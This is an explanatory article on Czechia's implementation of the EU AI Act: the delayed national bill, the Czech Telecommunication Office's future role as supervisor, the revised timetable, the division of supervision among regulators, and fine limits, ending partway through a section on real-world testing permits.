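# How Czechia is implementing the EU AI Act, and the role of the Czech Telecommunication Office (ČTÚ)

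## What must Czechia do under the EU AI Act, and how far has it got?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until 2030. Because it is an EU regulation, it binds companies and public bodies in Czechia directly, as a Czech statute would. But each member state must choose its own supervisors, set rules on penalties and open a test environment for new AI systems. The deadline for naming the supervisors was 2 August 2025. The Czech government approved a draft Act on Artificial Intelligence on 9 November 2026, but parliament has not yet passed it. The bill would make the Czech Telecommunication Office (ČTÚ) the main AI supervisor.

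### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act regulates AI systems mostly by what people use them for, and the duties grow with the risk. It bans a short list of practices. In a leaflet for the public, ČTÚ calls these "unacceptable risks" and gives subliminal manipulation as its first example. Live facial recognition by police in public places is also banned, with exceptions, and has already led to a dispute over cameras at Czech airports.

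High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. Their makers must manage risks, document how the systems work and make sure people can oversee them. These systems fall into two groups with different starting dates. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, access to essential services, migration and justice. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as the one on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I when it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product already needs an outside assessment. The Czech Agency for Standardization (ČAS) gave everyday examples of high-risk systems in *Vláda schválila klíčový dokument pro rozvoj i bezpečnost AI v Česku* (2025): software that sorts CVs, automated assessment of visa applications, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

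The Act also sets transparency duties. A provider whose system generates synthetic sound, images, video or text must mark the output so that machines can recognise it as artificial. Most everyday software falls into none of these groups, and the Act requires little for it beyond helping staff understand the AI they work with. The AI Office inside the European Commission, rather than national authorities, supervises general-purpose models, the large models underneath chatbots.

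The duties fall on two main roles, providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or places it on the market, and a deployer uses one in its work. For example, a Brno firm that sells CV-sorting software is a provider, and an employer that uses it to sort job applications is a deployer. *AI omnibus* (2026), published on the legal portal epravo.cz, describes deployers as professional users, so a person who uses a chatbot at home is not one.

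### What the Act leaves to member states

The Act can bind that employer directly even if no Czech office has the job of checking compliance. It builds on an older EU product safety system, in which national offices monitor their own markets, and it gives governments wide freedom to choose those offices. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that keeps a public guide to the Act, contrasts Cyprus, where one commissioner holds every role, with Finland, which spread the work over many existing agencies. The Act also sets upper limits for fines, but Article 99 requires each state to lay down the rules for imposing them. A national law therefore has to name the responsible office and set the procedure and the fines.

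Czechia owes the following:

- A market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems and their users against the Act and can order corrections or impose fines. One such authority must also act as the single point of contact for the Commission, other states and the public. The bill gives both roles to ČTÚ, and narrower fields to the Czech National Bank and the Office for Personal Data Protection.
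- A notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify AI systems. The bill names the Office for Technical Standardization, Metrology and State Testing (ÚNMZ). Only some high-risk systems need outside certification, mainly certain biometric systems and products that already need it under other EU law.
- Rules on penalties, which so far exist only in the bill.
- At least one regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which a firm develops or tests an AI system under an authority's guidance before release. ČAS would run it.
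- A list of public bodies that protect fundamental rights and may request documents about high-risk systems. States had to publish it by 2 November 2024. The Commission's consolidated list has two Czech bodies on it.

The list of fundamental-rights bodies is the only item that Czechia has finished.

### The timetable after the AI Omnibus

The dates changed in July 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, largely because the technical standards that would show providers how to comply were late. Under the original proposal, according to epravo.cz, the high-risk rules would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidance were available, and no later than fixed final dates. The negotiators dropped that mechanism and kept only fixed dates. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation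 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules would otherwise have begun.

| Date | What applies or falls due | Date before the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; AI literacy duty | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Member states name their authorities | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties | Same |
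| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | New rule |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of synthetic content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | National sandbox in operation | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for the products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 |
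| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities comply | Same |

Under the adopted text, the high-risk duties do not apply to an employer with CV-sorting software until December 2027, and the Czech state has until August 2027 to open its sandbox. Some Czech reports still give the old dates. The day before the cabinet vote, the news site Domácí Politika wrote in *Dozor nad AI dostane ČTÚ. Unijní termín Česko minulo před rokem* (2026) that the rules for high-risk systems in health care, schools, employment and the courts had begun on 2 August 2026, and that the sandbox was due on the same day.

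The transparency duties that began on 2 August 2026 are narrower, but they apply to many more firms. Czechia still has no statute that sets penalties for breaching them or the Act's bans, although the duties have applied for four months and the bans for 22. *AI Act vstupuje do další fáze* (Dolejš, 2026), an article in a Czech magazine for IT managers, said that most companies now had concrete and enforceable duties, but "enforceable" is premature without such a statute.

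Parliament and the Council said they postponed the high-risk rules because the standards and the national authorities were not ready on time. Czechia was one of the states that were late in naming authorities, so it contributed to the problem the Omnibus was meant to solve. The Omnibus gave firms more time but did not move the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming authorities, so governments that had missed it remained in breach.

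### The bill's path from May 2025 to the Chamber of Deputies

Work on the bill began under Prime Minister Petr Fiala. On 28 May 2025 the cabinet adopted Resolution No. 394, which approved a plan for implementing the AI Act and assigned the drafting to the Ministry of Industry and Trade (MPO). ČAS announced the same day that ČTÚ would be the market surveillance authority, ÚNMZ would be the notifying authority and ČAS itself would be in charge of the sandbox. Those roles have not changed. The cabinet approved the plan nine weeks before the EU deadline, too late for an ordinary Czech bill to pass both chambers of Parliament in time.

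MPO had a draft ready in September 2025, a month after the deadline, and opened it to comments from other ministries, public offices and business groups. The comment period closed in October. The Confederation of Industry (SP ČR) filed comments it classed as fundamental, including one on a duty to report certain changes to the supervisor within 15 days (*Připomínky Svazu průmyslu a dopravy České republiky k Návrhu zákona*, 2025).

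After the October 2025 election, Andrej Babiš's new cabinet took over the draft. Vláda ČR's *Plán legislativních prací vlády na zbývající část roku 2026* (2026), dated 23 March 2026, scheduled the bill to reach ministers that month and take effect in July. The Legislative Council, which advises the government on draft laws, discussed it in August, and the cabinet approved it on 9 November, about eight months behind the plan. The Omnibus may explain part of the delay, since MPO had to work its changes into the draft and the final text appeared only in late July. Domácí Politika reported that the bill went to the cabinet with two unresolved disputes between MPO and other offices, both about the supervisory roles.

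MPO (2026) announced the bill's approval together with a new Government Council for Artificial Intelligence, which the cabinet set up at the same meeting. The council advises and coordinates but has no part in enforcing the Act. Brejlová noted that day in *Česko má Radu pro umělou inteligenci, členy jsou Pěchouček nebo Rehák* that the bill still had to go to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house.

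The AI bill has made no visible progress in the Chamber. Poslanecká sněmovna's *Návrh pořadu 38. schůze* (2026), the proposed agenda for the session that opened on 3 December 2026, lists sixteen items, many of them first readings, but not the AI bill. One item is a separate bill on technical requirements for products, which would amend Act No. 87/2023 Coll. on product market surveillance, as the AI bill would. By 5 December there was no sign that the AI bill had had a first reading or received a print number, the number under which the Chamber files a proposal. The Chamber, the Senate and the president must still deal with it, so the law is unlikely to take effect before 2027. Preparations continue, and on 1 December an AI committee discussed the implementation of the Act and the Omnibus and the coming Czech sandbox, according to MPO (2026).

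### The threat of infringement proceedings

Domácí Politika reports that MPO warned in the explanatory report to the bill that the Commission could open infringement proceedings, the procedure by which it can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice. The March timetable had the same warning in a footnote.

The wording of that footnote suggests the government (Vláda ČR) thought a fine was less likely over the AI bill than over several other overdue bills. It noted a real possibility of a financial sanction under Article 260(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union for those bills, but only a threat of proceedings for the AI bill. Article 260(3) allows the Court to fine a state in its first judgment when the state has failed to report how it transposed a directive, and the AI Act is a regulation. Czechia would normally have to lose one case and then ignore the judgment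 before it paid anything, so a fine is a distant possibility.

To limit the delay, MPO proposes that the law take effect on the fifteenth day after its official publication. This avoids the weeks or months that a later fixed date would add, but it does not shorten the parliamentary stage, where the bill now is.

Most member states are late, as Czechia is. By the Future of Life Institute's count of 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, twelve, including Czechia, had partly done so, and six had designated neither. Among Czechia's neighbours, Poland was further along. A committee of its lower house was dealing with Senate amendments in early July, according to the Sejm's *Sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii* (2026). Slovakia's bill was at the government stage in August and was planned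 to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Teraz.sk's *Vláda* (2026).

### A "minimalist" law and its supporters

The Ministry of Industry and Trade (MPO) has taken what is known in Czech debate as a minimalist approach, which means doing what the AI Act requires of the state without adding Czech requirements on how firms may build or use AI. The bill therefore covers only authorities, procedures and penalties. Disagreement over what kind of law to pass does not seem to be the reason for the slow progress.

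The Confederation of Industry (SP ČR, 2025) wanted much the same before a draft existed. In a position of 13 January 2025, it called for a law that would keep administrative burdens as low as possible, and asked that industry and academia help write it. It also wanted uniform rules across member states. That is perhaps the best argument for a minimal law, since a firm that sells in several countries gains little from a common regulation if each parliament adds to it.

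ODS (2026), the largest party of the former government and now in opposition, agrees. On 29 April 2026 it adopted a shadow cabinet resolution calling for the Act to be implemented as quickly as possible, in minimal form and "without national add-ons" (*bez národních přílepků*). It criticised the Babiš government for talking about AI without taking quick and measurable steps. ODS itself had led the cabinet that missed the August 2025 deadline.

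Both groups still wanted a capable supervisor. The Confederation asked for enough money and staff to prepare the law and carry it out, and ODS asked for adequate conditions for ČTÚ and the other supervisors to do professional work. A bill with few rules of its own can still be expensive to implement, so the agreement may weaken once deputies debate the budget.

### The Czech campaign for postponement

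While the bill was being prepared, Czech officials asked the EU for more time. Jan Kavalírek, then the government's commissioner for AI, proposed a postponement to the Council of the EU on 6 June 2025, nine days after the Czech cabinet had approved its implementation plan. An August 2025 briefing from i-star.cz reported that other states had rejected a Czech proposal to delay selected duties by two years. Support later grew, and the Commission made its own proposal in November.

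The postponement was less than two years, with sixteen extra months for the uses in Annex III and twelve for the products in Annex I. Sedlák's *Česko v Bruselu vyjednalo odklad kritizované regulace umělé inteligence* credits it largely to Czechia, which did ask early and got much of what it asked for. But Czechia's influence is hard to verify. The article's main source is Kavalírek, who has since continued the work as an "AI ambassador" for Central and Eastern Europe, and the late standards would have put pressure on the Commission regardless of who raised the issue first.

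Kavalírek argued for a delay on grounds of fairness. He told Sedlák that without one, states, firms and users would have risked penalties for failing to meet requirements that nobody was ready for and that lacked supporting infrastructure. The argument is persuasive for the high-risk rules, because a provider can hardly prove conformity without standards to measure against or a body to certify the result.

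The delay has a drawback that lasts beyond 2027, however. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that is on the market before the rules start is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, and its provider may keep selling units of the same model. A CV-sorting tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exemption matters less if such tools change often, and AI software tends to change a lot. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but there is no final deadline for those used by private employers.

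Open Czech opposition to the postponement is hard to find. The Czech Senate's *363rd Resolution of the Senate* (2026), of 11 February, comes closest, but it backs the new dates and objects to other parts of the Omnibus. The senators agreed with the government that providers could abuse a proposal to let them skip registration for systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk. They also feared that vague wording, for instance on staff training, would weaken the liability of providers and deployers. The final regulation largely gives the senators what they wanted on registration, keeping the duty and only shortening the form, but not on training. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but they no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a sufficient level of it.

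## Who will supervise AI in Czechia, and what can ČTÚ do today?

The bill divides AI supervision among three existing offices rather than creating a new authority. The Czech Telecommunication Office (ČTÚ) would get by far the widest share. The Czech National Bank (ČNB) would supervise AI at the financial firms it already oversees, and the Office for Personal Data Protection (ÚOOÚ) would supervise a group of sensitive uses, mostly in policing, migration and the courts. Until the bill becomes law, ČTÚ can explain the AI Act and prepare for its role, but it cannot inspect or fine firms.

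Most EU countries are dividing the work in a similar way. According to the think tank interface, 19 states had named or proposed their authorities by early 2026, and nearly all of them split supervision among several existing regulators. Only Poland and Lithuania chose a single supervisor, and only Poland is setting up a new institution.

### How the bill divides the work

| Office | Planned role | Example |
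|---|---|---|
| ČTÚ | Main market surveillance authority and single point of contact | CV-sorting software |
| ČNB | Market surveillance authority for financial firms | A bank's credit scoring |
| ÚOOÚ | Market surveillance authority for certain sensitive uses | Software that helps officials assess asylum applications |
| ÚNMZ | Notifying authority | A laboratory that wants to certify AI systems |
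| Public Defender of Rights | Protection of fundamental rights | Suspected discrimination by a public office |

ČTÚ would supervise AI generally, except where another sector regulator is responsible, according to *AI laws and regulation in Czech Republic*, a guide the law firm CMS wrote while the bill was still a draft. Some of the exceptions come from the AI Act. Article 74(3) assigns supervision of AI in products such as medical devices to the authority that already checks those products, unless the member state chooses another.

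ČNB's share of supervision under Article 74(6) covers high-risk systems that banks, insurers and other regulated financial firms place on the market or use, but only where the system is directly connected with their financial services.

The basis for ÚOOÚ's share is Article 74(8), which covers four groups of high-risk systems:

- biometric systems, where the purpose is law enforcement, border management, or justice and democracy
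- other law enforcement systems, such as those that assess the reliability of evidence
- systems for migration, asylum and border control
- systems for the administration of justice and democratic processes, such as those that help judges research the law

For these uses, a state must choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the same independence conditions. Most of the users are public bodies, so ÚOOÚ would mainly supervise other parts of the state. It could not interfere with judges' decisions.

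Suppose a job applicant believes that CV-sorting software rejected her unfairly. Neither ČNB nor ÚOOÚ covers hiring tools, so ČTÚ would take the case. It could check both the Brno firm that makes the software and the employer that uses it. If a bank's scoring system then refused her a loan, ČNB would take that case, because lending is a financial service.

The same bank can have two supervisors. If it uses AI to sort CVs, it should answer to ČTÚ for that tool, since hiring staff is not a financial service. If it buys its credit scoring from a software company that ČNB does not oversee, ČNB would check the bank and ČTÚ would probably check the software company. The high-risk duties in all these cases start only in December 2027.

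The applicant could also turn to the Public Defender of Rights, the Czech ombudsman. The Defender and ÚOOÚ are the two Czech bodies on the Act's list of fundamental-rights authorities. According to CMS, the Defender can investigate a suspected violation and issue recommendations. Either body could also ask ČTÚ to test a system.

The notifying authority, ÚNMZ, would deal with certifiers rather than complaints about AI systems. CMS mentions the Czech Metrology Institute as a possible certifier.

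CMS also lists the Ministry of the Interior, which would oversee public security and some aspects of digital administration, and the Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs, which would monitor how AI affects employment, including its improper use in hiring and firing. These tasks look more like the ministries' ordinary work than enforcement of the AI Act. When the cabinet approved the bill in November 2026, Brejlová named only ČTÚ, ČNB and ÚOOÚ as supervisors.

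### Why the government chose a telecoms regulator

The choice of supervisor was still open in 2024. White & Case's *AI Watch*, another law firm's guide, lists four candidates from that time: the Ministry of Industry and Trade (MPO), the Office of the Government, ÚOOÚ and ČTÚ. It also lists the criteria officials were weighing, taken from a government presentation of May 2024: how far to centralise supervision, where the state already had experts, how the job would fit with other digital and cybersecurity rules, and how many organisations the supervisor would have to watch.

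ČTÚ's main advantage was probably that supervising AI fit with its work on other digital rules. In 2023 the government had made it the national coordinator under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms and other internet intermediaries. The reasons an MPO spokesman gave at the time also apply to AI. He said the decision would unify oversight of European digital rules and give the market more legal certainty, Czech Daily reported in *Czech Telecommunications Authority to Oversee Digital Economy*. He added that no Czech office was responsible for the digital economy as a whole, and that ÚOOÚ dealt with it only where personal data were concerned.

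ČTÚ is also an independent regulator, whereas MPO promotes the AI industry and writes the rules for it. The AI Act requires supervisors to act independently and impartially, which would have been harder to guarantee at a ministry or the Office of the Government.

ČTÚ's everyday work is less relevant to the new job. It issued 23,887 first-instance decisions in 2025, according to the *Annual report of the Czech Telecommunication Office for 2025*, but much of this work is routine. Of the 1,919 decisions that ČTÚ (2026) counted for May 2026, 1,905 concerned payment for services. The office has experience running large numbers of administrative proceedings, but little practice in judging, for example, whether a hiring algorithm is fair.

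ČTÚ was also designated coordinator for the DSA before it had the powers to do the job. The government sent the bill adapting Czech law to the DSA to the Chamber of Deputies on 12 December 2025, according to epravo.cz's *Návrh nového zákona o digitální ekonomice* (2026). Domácí Politika reported that the bill reached the Senate in November 2026, after 142 deputies had voted for it. By then ČTÚ had been coordinator for about three years. At the same pace, the Chamber would finish the AI bill in autumn 2027, shortly before the high-risk rules for hiring and credit scoring begin.

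### What ČTÚ may do before the bill passes

ČTÚ's present role rests on the government resolution of May 2025, not a statute. ČTÚ describes the resolution as a proposal that it become the market surveillance authority. It says that until the law passes, it can use only those powers under the AI Act "that do not interfere with the rights and obligations of entities". This is because the Czech constitution lets the state impose duties on people and firms only on the basis of a law, and the AI Act lets each country decide which office may enforce it.

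In the press release on its new AI unit, ČTÚ (2026) imprecisely called itself one of the designated market surveillance authorities. The government has picked it for the role, but parliament has not yet given it the powers.

Some tasks on ČTÚ's list for the future supervisor do not affect anyone's rights, so ČTÚ can do them now. It can build up expertise and stay in contact with the Commission and supervisors in other countries. It cannot yet inspect providers, order corrections, impose sanctions or approve tests of AI systems in real-world conditions. It also cannot yet let a high-risk system onto the market before its assessment is complete, which the Act allows for exceptional reasons such as public security.

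Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious. If a customer complains to ČTÚ today that an online shop's chatbot never told her this, ČTÚ can explain the rules to her and perhaps ask the company informally to fix the problem. But it cannot fine the company or force it to reply, hand over documents or change the chatbot. If the breach ends before the Czech law takes effect, it will probably go unpunished, because penalties do not normally apply to earlier conduct.

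Some complaints will fall outside ČTÚ's remit even after the bill passes. ČTÚ's guidance *2 August 2026 as a key date for the transparency rules* (2026), issued two days before the transparency duties began, notes that the European AI Office will enforce Article 50 in some cases, depending partly on who provides the underlying model. The AI Office is responsible when one company makes both the model and the chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. ČTÚ would normally handle complaints about a Czech firm's chatbot that runs on another company's model. If a complaint is about personal data, ÚOOÚ can already act under data protection law.

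### ČTÚ's guidance, events and new AI unit

Most of ČTÚ's work on AI so far has been preparation and advice. In 2025 it formed a "Tiger team" of six outside experts and four of its own staff, and held a workshop on the Act for industry and other public offices. It also worked with the other future supervisors on how to divide powers, according to its annual report. ČTÚ's *Monitoring report* (2026) records a second workshop, held on 9 April 2026, on education and the practical effects of the rules.

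On 24 June, ČTÚ and the Czech Artificial Intelligence Association held another webinar in a series, on what companies can expect from the supervisor. The June agenda of ČTÚ's governing Council also included a report on the office's readiness for that role. The EU's market surveillance authorities have begun to work out common rules for enforcing the transparency duties and the bans, so ČTÚ will not have to develop its methods alone.

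ČTÚ's most practical help to firms so far is its guidance of 31 July. ČTÚ advises them to work out whether they are a provider or a deployer, identify the duties of that role, and set up processes to meet them. A firm that uses its own AI system has the duties of both roles.

Providers must mark all synthetic content, while deployers must label only deepfakes and AI-generated texts that inform the public on matters of public interest. ČTÚ suggests visible labels such as "AI generated" for fully synthetic content and "AI modified" for altered content. Deployers that use AI to recognise emotions or to sort people by biometric features must tell the people concerned, with some exceptions, such as for detecting crime. The guidance is not binding, and ČTÚ refers firms to the Commission's guidelines and the EU code of practice on marking AI-generated content for details.

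In September 2026, ČTÚ launched Digitální maják (Digital Lighthouse), a portal for the general public about online risks that also covers people's rights in relation to AI, as Slížek reported in *Jak chránit děti před online riziky či jaká práva máme vůči AI*.

The AI supervision unit opened on 1 September 2026 with four people. Anna Hroudová leads it, and ČTÚ says the other three have experience in fields such as law, technology and analytics.

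Hroudová came from the Confederation of Industry (SP ČR), a business group that submitted comments on the bill to MPO in 2025. She had worked there since 2021, most recently as manager for the digital economy, and was the contact person for those comments. Sedlák's *Už víme, kdo bude dohlížet na regulaci umělé inteligence v Česku* reports that she previously spent more than four years in public relations at T-Mobile. She will now supervise companies whose interests she recently represented, including on this law. This is a potential conflict of interest, though it does not mean she will favour them. Marek Ebert, who chairs ČTÚ's Council, told Sedlák that her knowledge of AI and digital regulation would benefit the office.

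Hroudová wants supervision to focus on real risks and to give firms as much certainty as possible about what ČTÚ expects of them. In the leaflet *AI Act v ČR*, ČTÚ promises that its staff will be "guides, not bailiffs" (*průvodci, ne drábové*), whose main job is to educate and explain. This approach suits an office that cannot punish anyone, and it may remain the quickest way to get small firms to comply. It will be less effective against companies that knowingly ignore the rules, and ČTÚ will need inspectors to deal with them.

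### Staff and money

ČTÚ needs at least 24 new posts in three new departments, according to Domácí Politika's summary of the bill's explanatory report. The unit that opened in September has four people. The enlarged staff would have to cover every field that the Act or the bill does not give to another authority, from hiring and education to chatbots and deepfakes. They would handle complaints, carry out inspections, run penalty proceedings and act as the contact for Brussels.

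The whole law, not just ČTÚ's part, would cost more than CZK 207 million (roughly EUR 8.5 million) from 2026 to 2028, an average of about CZK 69 million a year, and corresponding amounts after that. Since the law is unlikely to take effect before 2027, much of the spending will probably start later than MPO planned.

The postponement of the high-risk rules gives ČTÚ until December 2027 to recruit people for the most demanding part of the job. But it would have to enforce the bans and the transparency duties from the day the law takes effect, possibly with a team not much larger than its current one.

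### The disputes with ÚOOÚ and NÚKIB

Both disputes that MPO took to the cabinet involved offices that did not want all the work the bill would give them. ÚOOÚ questioned its role and argued that it would not get enough money for its new tasks. That argument is plausible. In 2025, ÚOOÚ received more than 2,500 complaints and more than 1,300 suggestions about data protection, the most so far, according to MLex's *Czech data regulator lacks staff to deal with growing pressure, report says* (2026). It asked for more staff and proposed sharing back-office work with other agencies.

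MPO nevertheless kept ÚOOÚ in the bill, a decision the AI Act supports. Article 74(8) allows only a data protection authority or an equally independent body to supervise police and migration uses of AI, so MPO could not give these to ČTÚ without first making sure that it met the same conditions. On funding, however, the Act supports ÚOOÚ, because it requires states to give their supervisors adequate money and staff.

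The National Cyber and Information Security Agency (NÚKIB) had a narrower objection. It wanted to give opinions only on questions that fall under its own laws, which suggests that MPO's draft would have required more. MPO's version is reasonable in that high-risk AI systems must be secure against cyberattacks, and NÚKIB already has expertise in this that ČTÚ would otherwise have to develop or hire. But NÚKIB could end up assessing AI products that no cybersecurity law makes it responsible for, which would take time away from its main work.

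The cabinet approved the bill with ÚOOÚ still among the supervisors, so the office's challenge to its role failed. It is unclear whether ÚOOÚ won more money or which version of NÚKIB's duty the cabinet adopted. Neither MPO's announcement of the approval nor Brejlová's report on the vote mentions these disputes.

### Who coordinates AI policy

Several other bodies shape Czech AI policy without supervising anyone. The most important is MPO, the ministry responsible for putting the AI Act into effect (its *gestor*). MPO also runs the national AI strategy and, according to a 2025 press release from ÚNMZ, has the task of setting up a competence centre for AI in e-government.

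The new Government Council for AI is to coordinate the national AI strategy and prepare proposals for major government decisions. MPO says the Council will concentrate on the use of AI in public administration, smaller firms and startups. It can take its suggestions to Lukáš Kačena, who holds Jan Kavalírek's former post of government commissioner for AI, to selected ministers, or directly to the prime minister, who chairs the Council. According to Brejlová, the members include Michal Pěchouček, rector of the Czech Technical University in Prague, and Martin Rehák, founder of Resistant AI. Members are unpaid, and MPO runs the Council within its existing budget.

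The AI Committee is a separate body that has discussed the Act's implementation and the planned Czech sandbox, so it seems to be more involved in the details of the Act.

ČTÚ, MPO, NÚKIB and the Ministry of the Interior have already helped write *Etické a odpovědné využívání AI ve veřejné správě* (2026), a guide to the ethical and responsible use of AI in public administration. The civil service section of the Office of the Government led the work in February 2026. Once the bill passes, ČTÚ will supervise many of the public bodies the guide is meant for.

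## What would the Czech law mean for a company or a public body?

Under the bill, supervisors could inspect companies and public bodies and fine them for breaching the AI Act. For minor faults, the supervisor could first give them time to fix them. Fines could be up to EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a company, and up to CZK 10 million for a public body. The bill would also create two permits for high-risk systems and a legal basis for the regulatory sandbox.

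Most of the time limits below come from the 2025 draft, as summarised by the attorney Preuss (2026) in *The Czech draft law on artificial intelligence (AI)*. MPO revised the bill before the cabinet approved it in November 2026, so some limits may have changed.

### From a complaint to a fine

A case can start with a complaint or an inspection the supervisor opens itself. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach may complain, whether or not it harmed them. If the case concerns a high-risk system, the supervisor can demand the provider's technical documentation and training data. It can ask for the source code only if other checks are not enough.

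For a less serious breach, the 2025 draft lets the supervisor send a warning that gives the firm at least 15 days from receipt to fix the problem. Preuss gives incomplete documentation and poor information for users as examples of faults that could be fixed in that time. The approved bill keeps the warning. In a post of 9 November 2026, mirrored on Zprávobot.news, MPO wrote that the authority may first ask the firm to fix the breach and will not open offence proceedings if the firm does so. Since the wording is "may", the firm has no right to a warning.

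A warning works well for a problem like a missing website notice. It does less for a job applicant already rejected by badly run software, since the employer can avoid a fine by using the software properly from then on. Some firms may also wait for a warning before complying. The supervisor can discourage this by going straight to proceedings when a firm has clearly ignored the rules.

The supervisor would have less freedom to allow delays when a system is dangerous. If a system breaks the rules and puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, Article 79 requires the supervisor to order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.

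If the firm does not fix the fault, or the breach is too serious for a warning, the supervisor can open proceedings for an administrative offence (*přestupek*) and impose a fine. The supervisor would be ČTÚ in most cases, and ČNB or ÚOOÚ in their own fields. The AI Act sets its limits on fines in euros, so under the draft the supervisor would convert the fine at ČNB's exchange rate and round it up to a whole crown. The firm could challenge the decision in court.

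The draft sets a limitation period of five years. Certain steps, such as the opening of proceedings, normally restart the period under Czech law, but the draft sets an absolute limit of eight years. For example, if a breach ended in January 2028, the authority could punish it until January 2033 or, if the period restarted, until January 2036 at the latest. The general Czech act on offences allows three years for offences with fines of this size, with an absolute limit of five. The longer period may be justified because AI breaches can stay hidden for a long time, since an applicant, for instance, rarely finds out how software ranked her.

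### How large the fines could be

Article 99 of the AI Act sets three levels of fines, each with a fixed amount and a share of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized firms, including startups. The table shows the limits for two companies, along with the Czech limit for public bodies reported by Domácí Politika.

| Breach | Limit in the AI Act | Company with EUR 1 billion turnover | Small firm with EUR 10 million turnover | Czech public body |
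|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | EUR 35 million or 7% | EUR 70 million | EUR 700,000 | CZK 10 million |
| Transparency duties and most high-risk duties | EUR 15 million or 3% | EUR 30 million | EUR 300,000 | CZK 10 million |
| Incorrect or misleading information given to an authority | EUR 7.5 million or 1% | EUR 10 million | EUR 100,000 | CZK 10 million |

The highest level now covers ten banned practices. *EU Oversight of AI in Corporate Environments*, a guide by the law firm ARROWS, lists eight earlier bans and two that took effect on 2 December 2026.

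Lucie Malá of the Czech Artificial Intelligence Association said in an interview with Hovorka (*Nová pravidla pro AI*) that an online shop becomes a provider if it orders a custom-made chatbot and runs it under its own brand. The shop must then make sure that customers know from the first contact that they are talking to AI. If it bought a ready-made chatbot instead, the duty would fall mainly on the chatbot's maker. Malá added that neither the words "virtual assistant" nor a sentence in the terms and conditions is enough.

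This shop calls its chatbot only a virtual assistant. ČTÚ sends it a warning, and the shop can end the matter by adding one sentence to the chatbot's greeting. If it refuses, the maximum fine depends on its size. If its turnover is EUR 1 billion, the limit is 3% of turnover, or EUR 30 million, because that is more than EUR 15 million. If it is a small firm with a turnover of EUR 10 million, the limit is 3% of turnover, or EUR 300,000.

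A ministry with the same chatbot on its website would face a fine of up to CZK 10 million, or about EUR 410,000. That is more than the small shop's maximum but about a seventieth of the large company's.

Article 99 lets each member state decide how far to fine its public bodies, so Czechia can set a low limit. There are good reasons to do so, since a fine on a ministry mostly moves money within the state budget, and a large fine on a public hospital could reduce the money for patients. But the state uses AI in some of the most sensitive fields, such as asylum and policing, and asylum applicants cannot choose another authority to handle their case. For public bodies, an order to correct a system or stop using it will probably matter more than the fine.

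Small firms get less protection if they belong to a large group. The EU definition of a small or medium-sized firm generally counts the staff and turnover of the companies that control the firm. A Czech subsidiary with EUR 10 million in turnover and a large foreign parent would therefore face the higher limit.

The AI Omnibus also lowered the maximum fines for small mid-caps, companies too large to count as medium-sized but with fewer than 750 employees. A mid-cap with a turnover of EUR 100 million would now face a fine of at most EUR 3 million for the chatbot, instead of EUR 15 million. According to epravo.cz, the lower limits do not apply to banned practices, for which the same company could still be fined up to EUR 35 million. In *Digitální omnibus* (2025), the Confederation of Industry (SP ČR) welcomed the changes to penalties and the simpler documentation for these companies.

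All these figures are maximums. When setting a fine, the authority must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether the firm cooperated. No Czech authority has yet imposed a fine under the AI Act, so firms can't use past decisions to estimate a typical amount.

Many common uses of AI fall outside the transparency rules. Malá said that a shop using AI to personalise offers or newsletters mainly has to follow data protection and consumer law. Dohnal (2026) notes in *Legal News for Businesses in the Czech Republic* that a company publishing an AI-generated text on a matter of public interest does not have to label it if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

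### Permission to use a system before its assessment is finished

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority can permit a system's use before the assessment is complete, but only for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health, the environment or key infrastructure. This permit will have little use before the first high-risk rules start in December 2027.

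If floods overwhelmed the emergency line, for example, a company with software that ranks calls by urgency could apply to the supervisor for a permit to use it before its assessment was finished. The company would have to explain why the case is exceptional, and the supervisor would have to conclude that the software meets the substantive requirements for high-risk systems. The permit would last only for a limited time while the company completes the assessment. The Commission and other member states would have 15 days to object.

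The Czech draft gives the authority up to 120 days to decide, which is a long time in an emergency. The AI Act lets police and civil protection bodies start using a system in urgent cases and request the permit during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results. A private hospital, however, would have to wait for the decision.

Under the draft, only the applicant would be a party to the permit procedure. This should make the procedure faster, but the people affected by the system would have no formal say. The authority could later change the permit, or revoke it if the applicant no longer met the conditions.

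### Permission to test a system on real people

A provider may also want to try out a high-risk system in real conditions before putting it on the market. For example, the Brno firm might want to test its CV-sorting software on people applying for real jobs. Article 60 of the AI Act requires it to submit a test plan to the supervisor. The authority would check, among other things, that:

- the applicants have given informed consent and can withdraw at any time
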